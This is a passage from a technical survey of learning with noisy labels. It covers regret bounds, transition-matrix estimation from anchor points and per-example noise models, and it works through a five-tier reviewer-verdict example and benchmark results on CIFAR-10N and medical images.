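M(x) = (approval rate − ½) / (p − ½)

or zero if this ratio is negative. For flips that ignore the label it equals 1 − 2ρ(x), the factor in Menon and colleagues' theorem.

Let ε be the share of examples whose signal strength is at most κ. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any rule

clean regret ≤ ε + noisy regret / κ

We can split the examples into those with little signal and the rest. On those with little signal, the rule might be wrong every time, which adds at most ε to its clean regret. On the rest, each unit of clean regret produces at least κ units of noisy regret, so a rule with little noisy regret cannot have much clean regret there. If the model can represent the noisy Bayes classifier, plain training on n examples reduces the noisy regret roughly in proportion to 1/√n. In the limit, the clean regret is therefore at most ε.

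No other method can guarantee to do much better with noisy labels alone. Zhu and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a problem with low-signal share ε on which its expected regret is at least

(K − 1)/K · ε

plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. For the proof they put the whole share ε on a single example whose noisy label is always class 1. Its true class could be any of the K, and the data would look the same in every case, so any guess is wrong in K − 1 cases out of K.

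With ten classes and a low-signal share of 4%, the lower bound is 3.6% and the upper bound is 4%. With two classes, the lower bound is only half the upper one. The bounds differ because the lower bound allows for a learner that knows which examples lack signal and guesses at random on them, while plain training follows the misleading labels.

In a paper subtitled "Ignorance Is Bliss", Zhu and colleagues conclude that training which ignores the noise is nearly optimal in the worst case over all problems with the same share of low-signal examples. A particular problem may have structure that allows a learner to do much better, but information about that structure has to come from somewhere other than the noisy labels.

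Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, had reached a similar conclusion with a coarser measure. They assume that the false approval and false rejection rates sum to at most ρ < 1 for every example. Plain training then has a regret of at most 3ρ in the limit, and no learner can guarantee a regret below ρ/16 even if anchor points exist for both classes.

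The proof uses two situations that look identical to the learner. With ρ = 0.5, one example is positive with probability 2/3 in the first situation and 1/3 in the second. In the first, labellers flip a quarter of the positives and no negatives, so the share of positive labels is 0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2. In the second, they flip a quarter of the negatives and no positives, so the share is 1/3 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 1/2. All other examples are anchor points with the same noise in both situations. The learner can use anchor points to find only their own flip rates, so they do not help with that one example.

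This approach is limited because ρ measures how much noise there is, not whether the noise misleads. The upper bound exceeds 100% once ρ is above one third, even if the noise leaves the best label unchanged everywhere. Relative signal strength distinguishes noise that changes the best label from noise that doesn't. If an example has a high flip rate but positive relative signal strength, plain training loses nothing on it in the limit.

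### Noise that does no lasting harm

Zhu and colleagues call a problem *immune* if, for every example, the most probable label is the same under the clean and noisy posteriors. If every example has a definite label, the problem is immune exactly when each example's true label is more likely to be recorded than any other single label. In the transition matrix T(x), the diagonal entry must be the largest in each row, for every x. With ten classes, this can hold even if almost 90% of the labels are wrong, provided the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. With two classes, every error produces the same wrong label, so both flip rates must be below one half.

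If examples may be ambiguous in any way, immunity requires the stronger condition that the noise is symmetric at each example, with every wrong label equally likely, although the rate may differ between examples. Noise that favoured some labels over others would change which label is most likely for some sufficiently ambiguous example, as with the answer above that was 55% likely to be right.

In simulations with symmetric noise, accuracy collapsed where the theory predicts. A small neural network learning to read the digits 0 to 9 was still 97% accurate when 70% of the training labels were wrong and 85% accurate when 85% were wrong, but only 9% accurate when 90% were wrong. Logistic regression on two overlapping clouds of points averaged 89% accuracy with 40% wrong labels and 65% with 50%. With 60% wrong labels, it averaged 12%, because it had learned the labels quite well and most of them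 were wrong.

Wei and colleagues had crowdworkers relabel the photographs in CIFAR-10N, and the workers' errors are mostly harmless in this sense. In the "worst" set of labels, 40.21% are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained one simple classifier on the clean labels and another on these noisy ones, and used the classifiers' predictions to estimate the two posteriors. From these estimates, they conjecture that at most 4% of images have noisy labels that carry no signal. Most wrong labels are scattered, so correct labels on similar photographs outnumber them.

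The accuracy figures fit this estimate. Zhu and colleagues took features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and fitted logistic regression to the noisy labels as if they were correct. The classifier was 95.71% accurate, about 3.5 percentage points below the 99.25% it reached with clean labels. On the four less noisy sets of CIFAR-10N labels, this method beat every specialised method on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time. On the worst set, it came second to ProMix, which reached 96.34%.

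Much of that success comes from DINOv2 rather than from ignoring the noise. With features from a smaller network trained on the CIFAR-10 images without labels, the same procedure reached only 87.84% on the worst set. Clean labels would have raised this only to 92.48%, so the loss due to noise was similar, at 4.6 points. The simple classifier also matters, because large networks trained from start to finish on noisy labels tend to memorise the errors.

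### The five-tier example

The five-tier example has an overall error rate of 25.5%, lower than that of the worst CIFAR-10N labels, but a learner that ignores the noise does far worse on it. If the learner has unlimited data and can tell the kinds of answer apart, it can estimate the approval rate of each kind. It accepts right answers in every tier, because reviewers approve 95% of them. It also rejects wrong answers in tiers A, B and C, which reviewers approve at most 45% of the time. But it accepts wrong answers in tiers D and E, which reviewers approve 65% and 95% of the time. These make up half of each tier and 20% of all answers, so the learner's error rate is 20%.

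Now suppose that the learner knows T(x), meaning the two flip rates in each tier. It should accept an answer when p is above one half. With a false rejection rate r and a false approval rate a, which sum to less than one, the formula for p turns this into a cut-off on the approval rate:

accept if approval rate > (1 − r + a) / 2

In tier D, right answers have an approval rate of 95% and wrong ones 65%. The cut-off is halfway between, at (0.95 + 0.65) / 2 = 80%, so the learner now separates them perfectly. In tier E, reviewers approve right and wrong answers equally often, so no cut-off can separate them. The learner gets half of that tier wrong, which leaves an overall error rate of 10%.

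| Tier | Signal strength of wrong answers | Cut-off if T(x) is known | Error when ignoring the noise | Error when T(x) is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0.6 | 57.5% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0.1 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 0 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| E | 0 | None works | 50% | 50% |
| All | | | 20% | 10% |

The signal strength is 0.9 for the answers the learner gets right and zero for the 20% it gets wrong. Zhu and colleagues' upper bound therefore equals what plain training loses here. Their lower bound for two classes is 10%, but it matches the result for known T(x) only by coincidence, since it applies to learners that have only noisy labels.

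Tier C shows why a learner needs many verdicts when the signal is weak, even if it points to the right answer. Reviewers approve 45% of the tier's wrong answers, just below the 50% cut-off that plain training uses. A learner needs about 400 verdicts on comparable answers to estimate the approval rate precisely enough to put two standard errors between 45% and 50%. In tier A, where the rate is 5%, a handful is usually enough.

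Across tiers A to D, every right answer has a higher approval rate than every wrong one, and a single cut-off of 80% would separate them. But the learner cannot find that cut-off from the verdicts alone, because an unpopular right answer can look just like a wrong one from tier D.

For questions with definite answers, the two flip rates at a given level of difficulty define four regimes:

- *Mostly right*: both flip rates are below one half. The majority verdict is correct, and plain training works if there is enough data. Tiers A to C are in this regime.
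- *Misleading but recoverable*: one flip rate is one half or more, but false approvals plus false rejections come to less than one. The majority verdict cannot be relied on, yet right answers still get more approvals than wrong ones, so a learner that knows the flip rates can recover the truth. Tier D is in this regime.
- *Uninformative*: the two rates sum to exactly one. Right and wrong answers get equal approval, and even perfect knowledge of the rates is no help. Tier E is in this regime.
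- *Reversed*: the two rates sum to more than one, so wrong answers get more approvals than right ones.

None of the five tiers is reversed, but reviewers might approve wrong answers more often than right ones if the wrong answers were written to persuade and the right ones looked strange. Suppose they approved 98% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. A learner given these rates could still sort the answers perfectly by accepting those with an approval rate below 89%. Without the rates, it would treat high approval as a sign of correctness and rank the wrong answers first.

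*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires the two rates to sum to less than one at every x. This condition covers both the mostly right regime and the misleading but recoverable one. Plain training also needs the majority to be right.

### Why tolerance of massive random noise does not carry over

Deep learning is known for tolerating bad labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) took a set of handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image. A neural network trained on the result was 91% accurate on clean test images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels for every correct one reached 85%.

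Almost nine in ten of the digit labels were wrong, but the correct digit was still the most probable label for every image, which is the ten-class equivalent of the mostly right regime. Each image had one correct label and 100 random ones, about 10 of which were correct by chance. That gave an average of 11 labels for the correct digit and 10 for each of the nine wrong digits, a margin of one label in 101. On many single images, chance made a wrong digit more common than the correct one. Across many similar images, the random labels largely cancelled out, and the small surplus of correct ones remained.

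Learning from such a weak signal takes more data, as in tier C. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits. The network did about as well as with uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. They did not test noise in which a wrong label was more frequent than the correct one. Their noise could depend only on an image's class, so hard images were no more likely to be mislabelled than easy ones of the same class.

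*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy under symmetric noise if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The limit is 90% for ten classes, but only 50% for a reviewer who approves or rejects. For noise in general, the paper conjectures that methods that use the noisy data will outperform those that leave it out.

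False approvals in tier D do not cancel out, because they all give the same wrong verdict and outnumber the correct rejections. In tier E, correct labels do not outnumber wrong ones, so training has no majority of correct labels to learn from. In the reversed regime, most labels favour the wrong answers.

Experiments by Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show how much the type of label noise can affect accuracy, even when the share of wrong labels stays the same. Half of the training labels were wrong in both of the following cases. With symmetric noise, logistic regression on DINOv2 features was 99.1% accurate. With artificial noise whose flip rates depended on the content of each image, their noise-ignoring method reached 74.7%.

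## Estimating one transition matrix from anchor points

In the five-tier example, a learner that knows the flip rates in every tier has an error rate of 10%, compared with 20% for one that ignores them. Developers rarely know these rates and have to estimate them. Most estimation methods assume class-conditional noise, so there is only one matrix T to find, and look for examples whose noisy labels reveal it.

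### How an anchor point reveals a row

Suppose a photograph certainly shows a cat, and people label such photographs "cat" 70% of the time, "dog" 20% and "fox" 10%. The "dog" and "fox" labels can only be errors, so the three percentages are the "cat" row of T. In general, if x certainly belongs to class i, only the class-i term remains in the sum that gives the noisy posterior, and P(Ỹ = j | x) = Tᵢⱼ. Under class-conditional noise, the same row applies to every other photograph of a cat, including blurred ones.

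The learner does not know which examples are anchor points, but with two verdicts it can find them where the approval rate is lowest and highest. If some answers are certainly right, others are certainly wrong, and the false approval rate a and false rejection rate r sum to less than one, then the lowest approval rate in the data is a and the highest is 1 − r.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this idea to many classes. The usual procedure has four steps:

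1. Train a network on the noisy labels as if they were correct, so that its outputs estimate the noisy posterior.
2. For each class, find the example to which the network gives the highest probability of that noisy label.
3. Use all the network's output probabilities for that example as the class's row of T.
4. Train a second classifier with a loss that takes the estimated matrix into account.

Patrini and colleagues prove that the noisy posterior gives the rows of T, without any clean labels, if each class has a "perfect" example and the network models the noisy posterior accurately.

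Step 2 needs a further condition. *Dual T* (2020) notes that theorists had proved that searching for the most confident example works with two classes, but not with more. It can fail with three. If people label cats "cat" 40% of the time, "dog" 30% and "fox" 30%, and label dogs "dog" 55% and "cat" 45%, then the photographs most likely to get the label "cat" show dogs, even though the correct label is the most common one for both animals. To exclude such cases, *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* assumes that examples of a class receive that class's label more often than examples of any other class do.

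### Piles of approved and rejected answers

Statisticians call a closely related problem *mixture proportion estimation*. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) starts from two sets of examples. For a reviewer, these would be the approved answers and the rejected answers, each set mixing right and wrong answers in unknown proportions. The problem is to find the largest share of one set that could have the same make-up as the other.

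Suppose one kind of answer makes up 20 in every 1,000 rejected answers but only 2 in every 1,000 approved ones. Then at most a tenth of the approved answers can have the same mix as the rejected ones, because a larger share would contribute more than 2 answers of that kind per 1,000 approved answers. The tightest limit comes from the kind of answer that reviewers approve least often, so the method relies on the same extremes as a search for anchor points.

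Blanchard and colleagues need two conditions. First, the share of wrong answers in the approved pile and the share of right answers in the rejected pile must sum to less than one. Second, the distributions of right and wrong answers must be *mutually irreducible*, which means that neither is a mixture that contains the other. Roughly, each class needs some kinds of example that almost never come from the other class. This is slightly weaker than requiring anchor points, because the probability that an example belongs to a given class may approach one without reaching it.

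For any two piles that differ, exactly one solution meets both conditions, and it attributes as much of the overlap as possible to noise. The method therefore returns an answer even when the conditions are false. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that irreducibility can fail when every example has some chance of belonging to either class, as with ambiguous examples.

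For example, suppose every answer is either 90% or 10% likely to be right, and reviewers misjudge 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The approval rates are then 82% and 18%. A learner that treats these extremes as anchor points estimates both flip rates at 18% instead of 10%, which implies that every answer is definitely right or definitely wrong. According to *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023), almost all methods for the problem rely on irreducibility. The paper proposes a more general condition and a way to remove the existing methods' bias when that condition holds.

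### When no example is certain

If a chosen example is not an anchor point, its noisy posterior is a blend of several rows of T. Even a small error in T can change the predicted class. In a five-class illustration, *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* alters two entries of T, a change of 2% relative to the whole matrix. The inferred probability of the fourth class falls from 30% to 26% and that of the third rises from 25% to 28%, so the learner picks the wrong class.

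The paper's remedy, *T-Revision*, estimates an initial matrix from the examples with the most confident predictions, then adds a correction ΔT trained together with the classifier. The loss weights each example by the estimated probability that its recorded label is the true one, divided by the estimated probability of recording that label. If the matrix is correct, this loss converges to the loss on clean data as the amount of noisy data grows. T-Revision assumes that a better matrix should also lower the loss. The paper proves a bound on how well the classifier generalises from finite data, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, note that T-Revision and similar methods have no theoretical guarantee of performance.

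Their own method, *VolMinNet*, comes with a proof. Each example's noisy posterior is an average of the rows of T, weighted by its clean posterior. With three classes, the rows form the corners of a triangle that encloses all the examples, and anchor points lie on the corners. Without anchor points, many triangles fit around the examples, and VolMinNet looks for the smallest. It trains a classifier and a matrix together to fit the noisy labels, and penalizes the logarithm of the matrix's determinant to keep the triangle small.

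The smallest triangle is the correct one if the clean posteriors are *sufficiently scattered*. With three classes, we can plot them in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each class. The area that the examples span must contain the circle that touches all three sides, and a second, more technical condition rules out rotated solutions. No example has to belong to any class with certainty, but because the circle touches each side, every class must have some examples that certainly do not belong to it. Li and colleagues prove that the estimated matrix and classifier then converge to the true ones, if the noise is class-conditional and the correct label is the most common one within every class.

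This weaker condition doesn't help when the reviewer only approves or rejects. With two classes, the triangle becomes an interval from a to 1 − r, and the smallest interval containing all the approval rates runs from the lowest rate to the highest. This gives the same estimate as before, which is correct only if there are anchor points at both ends.

*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) uses the fact that noise makes examples harder to tell apart. Applying the same transition matrix to two clean posteriors never increases the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. With two verdicts, noise multiplies every distance by 1 − r − a. If r is 5% and a is 20%, the approval rates of a certainly right answer and a certainly wrong one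 differ by only 75 percentage points.

Many combinations of matrix and classifier fit the noisy labels equally well. The method of Zhang and colleagues favours the one whose clean predictions differ most from one another. Every class must have anchor points in the data, but the learner does not have to find them. Under this assumption and some milder ones, the estimate of T is consistent.

### Errors in the noisy posterior

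Zhang and colleagues also wanted to avoid estimating T from a network's confidence. Networks trained on noisy labels tend to be overconfident, and their predictions can fall outside the triangle that the true matrix allows. A learner that picks the most extreme predictions is then likely to pick the least accurate ones.

*Dual T* deals with this by going through an intermediate class, which is the label that the network itself would assign. It factors the matrix into two:

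Tᵢⱼ = Σₗ P(network assigns l | Y = i) · P(Ỹ = j | network assigns l)

The first factor is the network's output at an anchor point. It has no estimation error if the anchor point is genuine, because the network's output defines the intermediate class. The second factor comes from counting how many of the examples the network assigns to class l have the noisy label j.

Suppose the network is 99% confident of the label "approve" at an anchor point for right answers, and reviewers approved 80% of the answers it labels "approve" and 15% of those it labels "reject". The estimated chance that reviewers approve a right answer is then 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.15 ≈ 79%, whereas the ordinary method would give 99%.

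The factorisation assumes that, given the network's label, the noisy label does not depend on the clean one. *Dual T* proves that its estimator, which still needs anchor points, has a smaller error than the ordinary one if the errors from counting and from predicting the noisy labels add up to no more than the error in the noisy posterior.

Yong, Pi and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic View of Label Noise Transition Matrix in Deep Learning*, show that existing methods, with or without anchor points, all look for the smallest matrix, by some measure of size, whose rows enclose the estimated noisy posteriors. If those estimates are inaccurate, the methods are inconsistent even with infinite data. They propose an alternative, ROBOT, and prove identifiability and consistency without requiring anchor points or a perfect noisy posterior. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix* objects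 that ROBOT depends on other assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice, for instance about which classifiers minimise its noise-robust loss.

### Averaging over many confident examples

That paper, from September 2026, replaces the most confident example with a group of examples. For each class j, the method learns a rule for accepting examples into the group. The rule should accept at least a share γ of all examples, and as few as possible whose noisy label is not j. The proportions of the noisy labels in the group then give the row of T for class j. The learner uses half the data to rank or classify the examples and the other half to choose the group and count its labels, so it never has to estimate the noisy posterior at a single point.

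With K classes, the error in each entry of the row is at most

C · (R + ε) + √(2 log(K/δ) / m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here m is the number of accepted examples, R is the smallest share of examples from other classes that any rule accepting a share γ can achieve, and ε measures how far the learned rule falls short of the best one. C grows as the noise makes classes harder to distinguish. For two verdicts it is 2 / (1 − r − a). The bound remains valid without anchor points, but R then never falls to zero, so the estimate keeps some bias.

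The error can fall faster than it would with a single anchor point. The last term halves with four times as many accepted examples, whereas the error in estimating a noisy posterior at a single point can shrink as slowly as n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of examples, α is the smoothness of the posterior and d is the number of features. At that rate, with α = 1 and only ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data.

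In experiments with random forests on images of 26 letters, with 20% of the labels wrong, the average error in the matrix entries was 0.044 with anchor points and 0.005 with the new method. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the error was 0.009 with anchor points and 0.006 with the better of the method's two versions. On a set of satellite data with 45% of labels flipped to one particular wrong class, anchor points did slightly better than both versions. All these tests used artificial class-conditional noise, so they do not show how well the method works when errors rise with difficulty.

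Difficulty would interfere with the choice of how many examples to accept. The paper recommends plotting the share of accepted examples that carry label j against the number accepted. The share fluctuates at first, settles on a plateau near the true entry of T, and drops once examples from other classes enter the group. The best choice is the largest group still on the plateau.

In the five-tier example, the share starts to drop much too early. To estimate the row for wrong answers, the learner first accepts the answers that reviewers reject most often, which are the wrong answers in tier A, rejected 95% of the time. Adding the wrong answers in tier B lowers the share rejected to 87.5%, and adding those in tier C lowers it to 77%. The learner would attribute this drop to right answers entering the group, although every accepted answer is still wrong. The plateau rule therefore stops at tier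 A and estimates a false approval rate of 5%.

### One matrix for easy and hard answers

All these methods assume that one matrix fits every example, which is reasonable in some applications. Blanchard and colleagues wanted to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector. Fission produces both, so physicists cannot obtain a pure sample of neutron pulses to train on. The contamination comes from the source and the background radiation, and there is no obvious reason for it to depend on how hard a pulse is to classify. Patrini and colleagues describe class-conditional noise as an approximation that can be useful when, for example, dog breeds are so similar that non-experts confuse them in any picture.

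Anchor points don't help in the five-tier example, where reviewers' mistakes concentrate on hard answers. Every answer there is definitely right or wrong, so every answer is an anchor point, and the condition that many papers try to relax holds perfectly. The learner uses the lowest and highest approval rates, which are 5%, for wrong answers in tier A, and 95%. From these it estimates that reviewers approve 5% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones. The cut-off is then (0.95 + 0.05) / 2 = 50%, the same as if the learner had ignored the noise, so the error stays at 20%.

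The other estimators give different numbers but do no better. With unlimited data, *Dual T* would count labels separately for the answers that the network assigns to "reject", which are the wrong answers in tiers A to C, and for those it assigns to "approve". It would estimate a false approval rate of 27% and a false rejection rate of 13%. The selective-classification estimator could ignore the plateau and accept 40% of all answers for each row. In the row for wrong answers, these would be exactly the wrong answers in tiers A to D, giving an estimated false approval rate of 34%.

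| Source of the estimate | False approval rate | Cut-off | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor points, or the smallest interval | 5% | 50% | 20% |
| Selective classification, stopping at the plateau | 5% | 50% | 20% |
| *Dual T* | 27% | 57% | 20% |
| Selective classification, accepting 40% | 34% | 64% | 20% |
| True average over all tiers | 46% | 70.5% | 10% |

If the learner knew the average false approval rate of 46% (last row), the cut-off would rise to 70.5%, high enough to reject the wrong answers in tier D, which 65% of reviewers approve. The error would fall to 10%, as low as with full knowledge of T(x), but this match is a coincidence. If 75% of reviewers approved the wrong answers in tier D, the average would be 48% and the cut-off 71.5%, so the learner would accept all those answers.

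The learner also cannot discover from its noisy labels that a rate of 46% would work better. A matrix with that rate fits the noisy data badly, because it implies that reviewers approve at least 46% of every kind of answer, when they approve only 5% of the wrong answers in tier A. T-Revision checks its correction ΔT against held-out noisy labels, and that check would count against the matrix that gives the better classifier.

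Researchers still publish methods that estimate one matrix. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) avoids anchor points by training a model on labels classified as clean and using the model's predictions in place of the clean posterior. The estimate depends on which labels the filter selects as clean. If it selects labels on which reviewers agree, it will keep the false approvals in tier E.

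### Tasks without recognisable anchors

An anchor point is useful only if it can be identified from the noisy labels. A wrong answer in tier E meets the definition because it is certainly wrong, but 95% of reviewers approve it, so a search for the most confident examples can only misidentify it as an anchor point of the class "right".

People may be unable to label any answers to novel tasks with confidence. The learner can still find anchor points among familiar tasks, but the flip rates estimated from them may not apply to the novel tasks, and the learner may be unable to detect this from the noisy labels alone.

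Running the procedure separately at each level of difficulty would help in some cases. Within tier D, the lowest and highest approval rates are 65% and 95%, which give the correct flip rates and cut-off (80%). But the learner has to know which answers belong to tier D and that the tier contains both right and wrong answers. The procedure wouldn't help within tier E, because every answer there has the same approval rate, 95%.

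Smaller groups also contain fewer anchor points. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) warns that anchor points can be too scarce even when the learner knows the noisy posterior perfectly, and that relying on them makes it hard to estimate matrices for subsets of the data. The method in *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) builds each example's matrix from r shared parts and needs at least r anchor points in every class.

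### A test on medical images

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods, including T-Revision and VolMinNet, with plain training. One dataset, PathMNIST, contains 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and they added either symmetric or instance-dependent noise to its training labels. They also used real clinical labels. In DRTiD, community health workers had graded 3,100 photographs of retinas for diabetic eye disease, and an expert consensus provided the clean labels. In CheXpert, software had extracted the training labels for chest X-rays from radiologists' reports, and eight radiologists labelled the test images.

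The table gives each method's accuracy on clean test labels, in percent, at the point in training where the model did best on noisy validation labels. A developer without clean labels could choose that point the same way.

| Data and noise | Plain training | T-Revision | VolMinNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, 20% symmetric | 91.3 | 94.9 | 96.0 |
| PathMNIST, 50% symmetric | 93.0 | 87.2 | 92.8 |
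| PathMNIST, 20% instance-dependent | 93.4 | 91.5 | 90.8 |
| PathMNIST, 50% instance-dependent | 76.3 | 63.4 | 72.2 |
| DRTiD, clinical labels | 59.4 | 53.6 | 47.7 |
| CheXpert, clinical labels | 34.3 | 35.8 | 39.4 |

Both matrix methods beat plain training under mild symmetric noise. Under instance-dependent noise, they did worse than plain training at both noise rates, and T-Revision was 13 percentage points behind at the higher rate. On a set of skin images with very uneven class sizes, both methods scored 35% under 50% instance-dependent noise, compared with 67% for plain training. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of noise to the methods' assumption that noise does not depend on the image.

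That explanation is plausible, but the comparison also changes how the errors are spread across classes. Under symmetric noise, the correct label remains the most common even when half the labels are wrong. For the instance-dependent noise, the researchers trained a classifier on clean data and used its predictions to choose a plausible wrong label for each image. This concentrates the errors on a few classes, and it also hurt plain training, which dropped from 93% to 76%.

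With the instance-dependent noise too, a blurred image was no more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one, because Ma and colleagues drew each image's flip rate at random around the chosen average. The image affected only which wrong label it got. Their results show that matrix methods can do worse than plain training when one matrix does not fit the noise, but they do not measure the harm from errors that rise with difficulty.

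DRTiD is closer to that case, because less specialised workers supplied the noisy labels and experts supplied the clean ones. Both matrix methods did worse than plain training there, by 6 and 12 points. The CheXpert results are harder to interpret, because the matrix methods did better than plain training at the stage chosen with noisy validation labels but worse over the last few rounds of training, with plain training at 37%, T-Revision at 34% and VolMinNet at 29%.

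## Estimating a separate matrix for each example

One matrix cannot describe reviewers who catch 95% of the wrong answers in tier A but only 35% of those in tier D. The alternative is to estimate T(x), which gives each answer its own flip rates. One verdict per answer is not enough to determine those rates, so every method of this kind assumes something about how they vary across examples.

### Counting the unknowns

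Suppose a learner knows the exact approval rates of 100 answers. Under class-conditional noise, it has to find 102 unknowns from these rates: the probability that each answer is right, and two flip rates shared by all the answers. One anchor point for each class supplies the two missing values. If every answer has its own two flip rates, there are 300 unknowns, and each additional answer adds three more but only one approval rate. Anchor points then give no information about the other answers, as Im and Grigas showed with a lower bound.

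Li and colleagues, who developed VolMinNet, show the problem by writing the matrix as a product of two others. Suppose a reviewer judges each answer and a clerk records some of the judgments wrongly. If T₁ describes the reviewer's errors and T₂ the clerk's, the full matrix is T₁T₂. The records would be identical if the reviewer's judgments were the truth and only the clerk made mistakes.

Grouping examples that share a matrix reduces the number of unknowns. Liu and colleagues prove that one noisy label per example is enough to identify the matrices if the groups are known and each example has at least K informative features that are independent within each group and class, where K is the number of classes. If the groups are unknown, the required number of features rises to 2GK − 1, where G is the number of groups. With two verdicts and five tiers of difficulty, the learner needs two features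 if the tiers are known and 19 if they are not. Independent features are hard to find in text, where length, tone and technical vocabulary tend to vary together.

### Mixtures of a few shared matrices

*Part-dependent Label Noise* assumes that annotators judge an example by its parts, and that each part has its own transition matrix. The matrix for an example is then a weighted average of r shared ones:

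T(x) = h₁(x) · P¹ + … + hᵣ(x) · Pʳ

The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels and describe each example by the network's internal features.
2. Find r parts such that a weighted average of them approximately rebuilds each example. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one.
3. Find anchor points. The noisy posterior at each one gives a row of its own matrix.
4. Using the weights from step 2, choose the part matrices whose averages best reproduce those rows.
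5. Average the part matrices to get T(x) for all other examples.

The five-tier example happens to fit this model. Let P¹ be the matrix of tier A, for routine work, and P² that of tier E, for specialist work. Tier D is then one third routine and two thirds specialist, since its false approval rate is 5%/3 + 2 × 95%/3 = 65%, and tier B is one sixth specialist. A learner that knew these weights could calculate the false approval rate in tier E from tiers A and B. The rate rises by 15 percentage points from A to B, as the specialist share goes from zero to one sixth, so it would rise by six times as much, or 90 points, to reach 95% in tier E.

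However, extrapolating this far turns a one-point error in the rate for tier B into a six-point error in tier E. The search for anchor points adds to the problem because, among wrong answers, it picks the ones reviewers reject most often. These are all in tier A, where the specialist share is zero, so they provide no information about false approvals in specialist work.

The weights are also doubtful. A single false line can make a long proof wrong, yet it contributes little to rebuilding the text. A new kind of work may also contain parts that no anchor point shares. *Part-dependent Label Noise* acknowledges that its assumptions may be too strong and adds the correction from T-Revision as a safeguard.

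When half the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, the method beat its competitors by almost 10 percentage points. But, as in the medical-image tests by Ma and colleagues, an image's content affected which wrong label it got but not its chance of getting one. The result therefore supports using the method when examples differ in the kind of mistake labelers make on them, but not when they differ in difficulty.

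*MIND* (Ren, 2026) applies a similar mixture to labels produced by AI models, whose mistakes tend to be systematic. Each shared matrix describes an error mode, such as confusion about surfaces without texture, and an example's weights are the probabilities that it triggers each mode. *MIND* also proves that the matrices and weights are identifiable, apart from the order of the modes, under two conditions. First, each mode must have a region of the network's feature space where only that mode operates. Second, the matrices must have full rank and be diagonally dominant. In this field, diagonal dominance usually means that the correct label is the most common one for every class.

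The proof outline relies on diagonal dominance to recover the matrix within each region, but that is not enough. If every answer in a region is ambiguous, matrices with flip rates of 10% and 18% can fit the same verdicts, as they did in mixture proportion estimation, and both are diagonally dominant. Each region would therefore also need something like anchor points.

In practice, *MIND* treats its own classifier's predictions as the truth and counts how often each noisy label occurs with each prediction. Suppose one mode coincided exactly with tier D. A classifier trained on the verdicts would at first accept every answer there, because most reviewers do. The count would then give a false rejection rate of 20%, four times the true rate, and no estimate of the false approval rate. Ren reports better results than earlier methods on 3D scans of rooms, where the annotating models had mislabelled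 roughly 20% to 40% of the data. This result is encouraging for errors that follow visible features such as edges, but the theorem excludes tier D, where most wrong answers get the wrong verdict.

### Bounded flip rates

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, do not try to estimate every matrix. They look for *distilled examples*, whose most probable clean label the learner can be sure of despite the noise. They assume that the two flip rates sum to less than one for every example and, at first, that the learner knows an upper limit for each. An answer is then

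- more likely right than wrong if its approval rate is above (1 + aₘₐₓ)/2
- more likely wrong than right if its approval rate is below (1 − rₘₐₓ)/2

The first rule follows from the formula for the approval rate, a + (1 − r − a) · p. If p is at most one half, the approval rate is at most (1 − r + a)/2, which cannot exceed (1 + aₘₐₓ)/2. An answer with an approval rate above (1 + aₘₐₓ)/2 must therefore have p greater than one half. The second rule follows in the same way.

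The rules leave out all examples between the two cut-offs, so training on distilled examples alone is not statistically consistent. Cheng and colleagues therefore obtain clean labels for a few randomly chosen examples and reweight the training set to resemble the full data. They tested this on handwritten sixes and eights, with flip rates of up to 40%. Accuracy was 82.8% with plain training, 87.8% with distilled examples alone, and 88.3% with distilled examples and 20 clean labels. On a second set of images, accuracy fell from 74.7% with plain training to 71.9% with distilled examples alone, but adding 20 clean labels raised it to 78.3%.

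The method depends on the limits being true. In the five-tier example, reviewers reject at most 5% of right answers and approve at most 95% of wrong ones. The table shows the learner's results when the second limit is wrongly set to 49% and when it is correctly set to 95%.

| Answers | Approval rate | Assumed limit of 49% | True limit of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all tiers | 95% | Trusted as right | Left out |
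| Wrong, tiers A to C | 5% to 45% | Trusted as wrong | Trusted as wrong |
| Wrong, tier D | 65% | Left out | Left out |
| Wrong, tier E | 95% | Trusted as right | Left out |

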